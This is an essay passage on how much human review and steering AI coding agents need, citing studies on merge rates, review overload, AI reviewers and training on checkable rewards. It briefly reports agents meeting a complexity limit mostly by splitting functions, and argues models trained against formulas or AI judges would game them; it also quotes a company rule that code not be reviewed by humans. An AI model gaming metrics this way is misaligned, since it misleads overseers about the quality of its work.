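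The cases don't show how often this happens in ordinary programming, but the precaution is simple. The shop can give the agent a copy of the database with invented customers in place of the real ones, and keep the real database's password where the agent can't reach it. If a fault affects only one real order, a person can look up that order and give the agent the details it needs, without the customer's name and address.

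## How much human review does agent-written code take, and where does it help most?

A person reading the code for the shop's invoice page may notice that it never checks whether the invoice belongs to the customer viewing it, even if nobody wrote a test for that. But people can't read everything that agents write, so a team has to decide which changes to read closely, and whether a person would help more by stepping in before the code is written.

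### What a reviewer can notice

To propose a change, an author edits a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which shows the lines that changed. One or more reviewers read the changes and comment on them. The author replies and revises the code, and the reviewers look again. The cycle ends when somebody merges the change into the shared code or closes the pull request without merging it. An agent can be the author, a reviewer or both.

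Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to let customers change their address. The agent adds a form, saves the new address in the customer's account and tests that the next parcel goes there. All the tests pass. The reviewer happens to know that invoices don't store an address, and that the program looks it up in the account whenever somebody prints an invoice. So the reviewer asks what last year's invoices will show after a customer changes address. They would show the new address, but the accountant needs every invoice to stay as the shop issued it.

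Suppose an agent makes customer addresses editable, and editing one also changes the address on past invoices. Nobody had forbidden this because it couldn't happen while addresses were fixed. The owner would have struggled to list such a rule in advance, but a reviewer looking at a specific change only has to work out what it affects. Once the reviewer points out the problem, the agent can store a copy of the address with each invoice and add a test, which turns the unstated requirement into a measurable goal.

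*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes similar cases from real reviews. One project rejected a pull request written with Claude Code because it bypassed the project's own way of converting data for storage. In another, reviewers pointed out that existing themes could already do what the agent had added, with less complexity. Reviewers also miss problems. In an interview for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), an engineer recalled an AI-written fix that solved one problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging it.

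### How often people merge agents' work

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, which five agents had opened in public GitHub projects. The projects had merged 71.5% of these pull requests, and the rate varied with the type of task.

| Task | All five agents | Codex | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
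| Documentation | 84% | 92% | 71% | 61% |
| Automated test and build pipelines | 79% | 86% | 61% | 63% |
| Bug fixes | 64% | 82% | 43% | 42% |
| Performance | 55% | 68% | 35% | 27% |

Performance comes last for all three agents in the table, although speed is one of the easiest goals to measure. A change that makes a program faster may also make it harder to maintain, or may speed up a part that didn't matter. Watanabe and colleagues mention a performance change that was technically correct but missed the project's real bottlenecks. The differences between tasks may also come from reviewers' standards. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that projects may hold documentation to a lower standard.

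A rejected pull request is often weak evidence that the code was bad. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 of the unmerged pull requests, 38 of which were no longer available. They found that 228 had received no meaningful response from a person, another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests, and 99 failed the project's automatic checks. They classed only 34 as incorrect or incomplete implementations. Human contributors also get ignored. In a 2022 study cited by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), they most often blamed silence from maintainers for their abandoned pull requests.

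*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 353 rejections in the same dataset. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were for workflow reasons, such as a newer pull request replacing the old one, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

A merge isn't strong evidence of quality either. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or made one. Reviewers had intervened in 15.4%, often to deal with missing tests, build settings or the project's conventions. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who didn't own the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than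 core members did.

In the fairest comparison with human work, Watanabe and colleagues matched 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 with 567 human-written ones by the same people in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of those merged, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the human ones went in without revision. The agent's changes typically added 48 lines, compared with 24 for the human ones, and 40% of them served more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human ones.

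The maintainers who reviewed agents' fixes for METR were much harsher, and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. One likely reason is that METR gave them everything the agents produced, whereas people using Claude Code could look at the result first and submit only what they liked. The Claude Code merge rate therefore partly reflects its users' judgement.

### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

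In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

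He et al. report the share of pull requests that received each kind of review. Combining those shares with the growth in total pull requests shows roughly how many now receive each kind for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
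| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than before and commented on about two thirds more pull requests, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers who read a change carefully and had nothing to say probably don't explain that doubling.

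Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no extra rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers spent the additional time understanding the code rather than sending it back for changes.

Even so, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about the design, because teams usually undo a change when it visibly breaks something. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

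*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more commits and opened about 150% more pull requests, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

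Demirer and colleagues explain the drop-off with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. In a simplified version with equal weights, the output Y of a stage is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

X is the incoming code, H is the human effort, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. σ is estimated at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. While H stays at 1, tripling the code raises Y to 1.24, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. Raising this stage's output above that limit requires more human effort or a way to reduce the effort needed.

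The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. A team may put more into each release instead of releasing more often. Besides review, other human steps before a release take time, such as deciding what to build and finding customers.

Trials that time whole tasks avoid some of these problems. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, and allowed AI on a random selection of them. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though that result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools and estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although neither result rules out zero effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR therefore believes the real speedup is larger, but can't say by how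 much. Some developers also worked on other tasks while an agent was running, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

### What reviewers look at now

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The shift is partly because AI tools now catch many small faults before a person looks, and partly because reviewers don't have time for the details.

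Reviewers also see design problems later than they used to. Forty-four percent of respondents said that authors now discuss designs with reviewers less before writing the code, while 20% disagreed. An author can have an agent build the whole change before asking for feedback. The reviewer then gets a finished change, often a large one, and has to ask for a rewrite if the design is wrong. Pull requests were too large at least half the time, according to 47% of respondents.

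Agents didn't seem to have made every problem worse. About a third of reviewers said code ignored the project's architectural or stylistic conventions at least half the time, but as many thought this had become less common as thought it more common.

To save time, 57% of reviewers concentrate on selected parts of a pull request, and 36% read more or less closely depending on the risk. But their old ways of judging risk now work less well. One interviewee used to review a reliable colleague's code less rigorously, but now reviews every change as rigorously as an intern's, because it's unclear how much of the code the colleague has checked.

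Watanabe and colleagues' matched pull requests give some idea of what people delegate. Claude Code pull requests were more often for tests (18.8% compared with 4.5%), refactoring (24.9% compared with 14.9%), and documentation (22.1% compared with 14.0%) than the developers' other pull requests. New features made up about 27% of both groups, so developers weren't keeping features for themselves. These are records of finished work, so they can't show how often somebody stopped an agent halfway and redirected it.

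### How much can AI reviewers take over?

Some companies have decided that people shouldn't review code at all. Newman and colleagues quote StrongDM's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". By contrast, guidelines from Debian, which produces a version of Linux, and from the security organisation OWASP require a person to review every pull request.

This disagreement depends partly on how many faults an AI reviewer finds. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects and 800 from one company's private code. Each contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. They gave an agent each change and the rest of the code, without telling it that there was a bug, and the agent listed the problems it found in order of severity.

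Claude Opus 5 identified the known bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of the open-source cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. The original human reviewers had missed half of these bugs, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of those. An AI reviewer can catch many bugs that people miss, at least in public code. On the private code, agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project.

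Agents also did worse on larger changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere. The address form bug is an example, because the form itself works and the fault is in how the shop prints invoices. Some agents missed bugs because they relied on a misleading description or comment. Telling the agent to explore more improved its performance by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more, while using several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

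The benchmark counts the bugs an agent finds but not its false alarms, which take up people's time. Yang and colleagues also removed comments about style, naming and restructuring, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can judge architecture.

An AI tool can find bugs without helping a human reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. Yet people who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume, and 54% said it missed important problems at least half the time. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so the survey can't show that the tools fail to help.

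An AI reviewer works best as an early filter. It can catch a crash or a missing check for the author to fix before anyone else spends time on the change. It is harder to replace a human reviewer who remembers, for example, how the accountant uses invoices, unless somebody has written that down where the agent will find it.

### Approving code that nobody has followed

Reviewing code is also how many developers keep up with a program that other people are changing. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and so was reluctant to let an agent do it. Storey calls a team's loss of shared understanding of its own software "cognitive debt".

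The author of a change normally understands it, but may not when an agent wrote the code. Among reviewers, 24% said that authors couldn't explain or justify a change at least half the time, and 49% said that this had become more common, while 26% said it had become less common. If the reviewer approves such a change without understanding it either, nobody on the team has what Naur called the theory of that part of the program.

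It's harder to say how much understanding teams have lost. In the survey, 62% agreed that reviews felt less like mentoring, but respondents were split on whether reviews had become less useful for understanding the code (43% agreed and 38% disagreed). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organisations that work on AI and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, on both AI-written and other changes. That rate would also fall if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on longer changes.

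It is also unclear how much harm the loss does. He et al. cite one study that found AI assistance weakened developers' understanding and sense of ownership, and a controlled experiment in which later developers found code written with AI no harder to extend than code written without it. An agent can also explain how unfamiliar code works, but it will have more difficulty explaining why the team chose one design over another if nobody recorded the reason.

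A team could ask whoever approves a change a question about it, as a quick check that they've followed the change far enough to know what it affects. For the address form, the question might be where a printed invoice gets its address.

### Five places to step in

A person can intervene long before a pull request exists, or after the customers have the result.

| What the person looks at | What they can catch | What it costs | Evidence |
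|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Work that nobody wants or that somebody has already done | A few minutes | Duplicates and unwanted features made up 30% of the rejections that Ehsani and colleagues could read |
| The plan | A design that doesn't fit, or a forgotten rule | Reading a page or two | Mostly reviewers' opinions |
| The interfaces | Badly placed boundaries between parts | Reading a list of functions with their inputs and outputs | Small experiments such as Canedo's |
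| Each change | Details that break a tacit requirement | Often 6 to 10 hours a week per reviewer | METR's maintainers turned down many fixes that had passed the tests |
| The running product | Behaviour that looks wrong to a user | Little reading, but customers may meet the fault first | Half of the open-source bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark came to light only after the merge |

The evidence in the last column shows what people can find at each point, but it isn't enough to rank the points. None of these studies compared similar teams doing the same work but stepping in at different points.

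The work needed to fix a mistake depends on when someone catches it. For example, a shop's software might print a customer's new address on copies of old invoices. The plan might say, "Save the new address in the customer's account and use it everywhere." Someone who knows about the invoices could object after reading that sentence, and almost no work would be lost. In the interfaces, the clue would be that the function for printing an invoice takes only the customer's current address. In the pull request, the reviewer has to think of the invoices while reading code that doesn't mention them. Once the shop is running, someone has to change an address and then reprint an old invoice to find the fault, which might not happen until an audit.

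Developers seem to favor measures taken before the reviewer starts. Newman and colleagues asked them which measures, apart from using AI to review, helped most with the burden of review. The most popular, which 27% put in their top two, was having authors review their own changes before submitting them. Giving reviewers more context on the author's intent came next, at 26%, even though only 36% had used it or seen it used. One manager asks the team to keep a plan with each change that explains the design and the reasons for it. Only 9% of the people invited took part in the survey, and opinions about what helps can be wrong, but a plan like that takes little effort to try.

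Writing down what everyone is supposed to know came third, at 19%. It saves reviewers from repeating themselves, because the coding agent and the reviewing agent can read the same notes. But one interviewee said that agents sometimes treated old decisions as strict rules, which nobody had intended.

Reviewing a plan can't entirely replace reading the code, because a good plan could still have led to the invoice page that showed customers one another's invoices. Linters can check the import rules, which leaves the reviewer free to look for problems like this.

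He and his colleagues advise companies to decide which pull requests can go through without a person, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The shop could let automatic checks and an AI reviewer approve new wording or a change to the layout of the sales report, but require a person to approve anything that touches payments, invoices or access to customers' data. A script can apply most of that policy by checking which folders a change affects. But the script would have let the address form through, because the agent edited only the accounts code, even though this also changed the invoices. Somebody who knows how the shop uses its invoices has to see the plan to catch that.

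## Is the need for steering shrinking as models improve?

A more capable agent might have spotted the problem with the address form without help. It could search the program for everything that uses a customer's address, find the invoices, and recognize from its training that accountants want old invoices left unchanged. But no model can plan for the owner's hope to sell through an online marketplace next year if the owner hasn't mentioned it. How far steering can shrink depends on how much of it corrects agents' mistakes rather than supplying decisions that only people can make.

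Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that collaboration between people and agents is "not a temporary workaround for immature models", partly because people's goals change as the work goes on. They contrast this with a common view that AI will take over coding, which would make research on how people work with agents only temporarily necessary. People may also turn more and more of their design judgement into checks, so that agents can work towards a good design as they now work towards passing tests.

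### Progress on work that people judge

The Remote Labor Index gives the best evidence that agents are improving at work that has no automatic check. Agents attempt freelance projects that real clients paid for, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

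This very fast improvement is evidence against the idea that agents get better only where a program can score them. But a freelance client has usually decided what to buy and written a brief, so much of the steering is done before the agent starts. The judges also look at the finished product, which may not show how hard it would be to change later, and that matters a lot for a customer accounts system, though hardly at all for a logo.

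Agents also need less help with research tasks at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of tasks delegated by its researchers that agents finish without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March figure for the shorter tasks.

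EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose agents could finish 60% of the easier tasks and 10% of the harder ones all year. If researchers raised the easier tasks from 26% to 72% of what they delegated, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. The models did improve over those months, so better delegation can't explain the whole rise, but the published rates don't show how much of it delegation explains.

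Anthropic has a measure that is closer to steering, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led". Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The figure is rough because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but a rise that large probably means people are giving fewer detailed instructions.

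### Does measurability explain what agents find hard?

Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

If measurability explained this, we would expect the opposite results. Code that serves a model can be checked in the same way as the shop's sales report, by timing it and comparing its output with the old version's. Monitoring involves reading graphs and logs and deciding whether something looks wrong, which is closer to judgement.

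The success rate may be lower for serving code because that work is harder. The rate for training runs may also be high because most runs have no problems. If 75 of 100 runs were fine, an agent that raised no false alarms and caught only 4 of the 25 real problems would be right 79 times, assuming OpenAI counts a quiet run without a false alarm as a success. People may also step in sooner when a mistake could reach users, which would lower the rate for serving code. A measurable goal gives an agent a way to find its mistakes, but the job can still be difficult.

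Two studies from August 2026 make a better comparison, because both concern AI safety research and have links to Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deceiving or flattering users. Public benchmarks already measured these behaviours. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable overall.

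The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the human ideas as a starting point, the results didn't improve. This is strong evidence that agents can do without advice on method when the goal is measurable. People still chose the ten behaviours, the benchmarks and the requirement to preserve general ability.

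The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested whether models could tell good research proposals from worse ones. Choosing between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and humans an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may barely have been better than chance.

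Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. A score slightly below 50% could be bad luck, since a model guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. Still, the rerun gives no sign that this kind of judgement is getting better as models improve in other ways.

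The agents in the training study could try many ideas and keep whatever scored well, so they didn't need to know in advance which was best. In TASTE, the models had to choose without trying anything. Choosing an architecture is usually more like TASTE, since the consequences may take a year to appear. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the chance to experiment seems a more plausible explanation for the different results than measurability alone.

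### How training on checkable rewards could create a gap

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can often do the scoring. For example, *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) describes work at Microsoft that uses "terminal-state rewards", which depend on the state the agent leaves things in when it finishes. Developers can use the same check to catch an agent's failures and to train it.

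In one common version of the method, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

A positive advantage makes the choices in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose an agent tries four times to add discount codes to the shop. In the third column below, the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In the last column, the reward also includes half of a reviewer's design score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

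| Attempt | Design score | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, tests and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, tidy | 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.65 |
| Works, tangled | 0.3 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Fails, tidy | 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| Fails, tangled | 0.3 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

When training scores solutions only by tests, it rewards a tangled solution that passes as much as a tidy one. If tangled solutions are quicker to get working, they will turn up more often among the passing attempts, so training could make them more common. This would fit the SlopCodeBench results, where newer models hadn't clearly stopped letting complexity build up. This kind of training can't use tasks that have no automatic score, so a model gets better at them only as far as its other skills carry over.

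Companies can also train models on people's reactions. Wang, Yang and colleagues note that adding human preferences to the training objective turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. They also describe how Cursor used more than 400 million daily decisions to accept or reject its code suggestions, and learned that the timing of a suggestion matters as much as its content. But developers make these decisions within seconds, so the data can show that a suggestion was annoying, but not that it put the discount rules in the wrong module.

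This explanation is plausible but unproven. AI companies publish little about how they train their best models, and open-ended work may be harder for reasons unrelated to rewards. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that a lot of skill carries over, or that companies have found good ways to reward work that only people can judge.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study that all three also worked on.

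Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and asked each agent to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Each had six days, $3,000 for its language model, additional computing credits, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without human help, but the graders gave the agents' two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both.

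The agents started well, with research directions close to the authors' own. They then dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although the papers hadn't met the agents' own standard. One of their main weaknesses was judging when a problem was adequately solved, which they could normally use a test suite to check.

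A verdict alone didn't help much, either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats to their findings when they needed to redesign the study or start again. Unlike a compiler error, which points to the line that needs fixing, a comment like "the conclusions don't follow from the evidence" leaves the agent to work out what to do.

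The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and saw nearly all the same failures. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports similar results in other sciences. Nine agents each wrote follow-up studies to 15 papers, and none of the 135 studies met all three of the benchmark's conditions, which used criteria that scientists had verified.

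There is good evidence of a gap between measurable and open-ended work, at least for ambitious research. There is less evidence that the gap is growing, because showing that would require measuring both kinds of work at two different times. The Kirgis experiment measured open-ended work only once, with models that newer ones have since overtaken. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even progress on measurable tasks is getting harder to track.

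The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that the gap may not hold progress back for long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. If agents can speed up the research that improves them, their judgement might improve as well.

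Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which weakens this reply. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's evidence therefore can't show that agents are catching up on open-ended work.

OpenAI researchers gave a more direct hint in interviews summarised by The Rundown AI. They criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. These are the impressions of a few people, but those people are well placed to notice a change.

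### Can more of design become a check?

Some problems that reviewers used to complain about are already easy to check. On 18 tasks from two open-source projects, METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that early-2025 agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of problems such as formatting, missing tests and poor code quality. Even without a better model, an agent can now fix the formatting errors that a linter flags, and a coverage tool can list the lines that no test runs.

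Code quality is harder. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest using formulas for complexity, readability and maintainability, which would spare people from rating every program. One of them is the maintainability index. A common version is

index = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

V is the size of the code, calculated from its symbols, G is the average cyclomatic complexity, and L is the average number of lines per function. Higher scores are meant to indicate more maintainable code. If an agent splits every function in half, the last term alone raises the index by about 11 points (16.2 × ln 2), even if the halves don't make sense separately. When Chapados and colleagues gave agents a complexity limit, the agents met it mostly by splitting functions. A model trained to score well on such a formula would presumably learn to do the same.

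Criteria written by people, such as FrontierCode's maintainers, can capture things that no general formula could. A company could in principle train a model on thousands of such lists. But a person or another model would still have to grade the answers on any criterion that isn't a plain test, and models are unreliable judges of design, as they were in ICAE-Bench. An agent trained against such a judge would learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including designs it scores highly by mistake.

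A more direct check would be to make the next few changes and see how much work they take. Suppose one agent builds the shop's discounts inside the orders module and another builds them separately. Fresh agents could then add gift cards, a student discount and a marketplace to both versions. The better design would be the one whose changes took less work and broke fewer tests. This used to take far too much work, but Krieger has already run an entire migration three times to improve its rules. Trainers could also reward models for writing code that takes less work to change later, which would favor tidy code without anyone having to define tidiness.

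Somebody still has to choose the changes, and the separate module will probably win the comparison only if they include something like the marketplace. An agent could propose a reasonable list based on what similar shops have needed. That would probably be good enough for many decisions and might be better than the owner's first guess. But the list would reflect the needs of a typical shop, and this owner may have other plans.

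### Decisions that people haven't made

Wang, Yang and colleagues accept that AI may eventually write nearly all code. They expect people's effort to move from writing code to specifying and evaluating it, because many decisions depend on personal taste, the organisation, or something only one person knows. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a field report from OpenAI and academic partners in which agents updated and sped up old scientific programs. Much of the researchers' work similarly moved from writing code to checking the results.

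But this shift doesn't show that people will always be needed for all of it. Checking is partly a response to agents' mistakes, so it should shrink as they make fewer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, already gained less than the average model from corrections during its work. METR also thought better prompting might fix many of the quality problems its maintainers found.

Even with better models, users may need to see a result before they know what they want. Wang, Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a portfolio website. The agent asks whether the site should be dark or light, then builds a first version and shows it to the user, who likes the home page but not the "about" page. The user couldn't have objected to the "about" page before it existed, however good the agent was.

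They also propose a way to measure how well an agent responds to such steering:

S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]

Here τ′ is what the agent does after the user intervenes, τ* is what the user wanted it to do, sim scores how alike the two are, and E is the average over many interventions. This measure works well for "use the company's logo" but less well for "make it feel warmer", because the user may not know what that means until they see the next version, in which case there is no τ* to compare with. Wang, Yang and colleagues note that simulated users tend to be too cooperative, whereas real ones change their minds halfway through. So benchmarks do the least to test the part of their argument that should last longest.

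Better agents can still make this kind of steering easier. If a first version takes ten minutes instead of a month, the owner can look at three checkouts and pick one without describing any of them. The owner can also get more decisions wrong without losing much time.

Suppose a separate discount module costs an extra £20 to build now and saves £100 of later work if the shop joins a marketplace. The module is worthwhile if the chance of joining is above 20%, because 0.2 × £100 = £20. If agents become ten times cheaper, these amounts fall to £2 and £10, but the threshold is still 20%, so the owner's plans are as relevant to the decision as before. However, leaving out a module the shop turns out to need now costs a net £8 instead of £80, so asking the owner may no longer be worth the interruption.

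This works only when an agent can repair a bad decision by doing more work. If the shop's software deletes a customer's invoices along with their account, and an auditor asks for the invoices two years later, a cheaper agent can't recover them.
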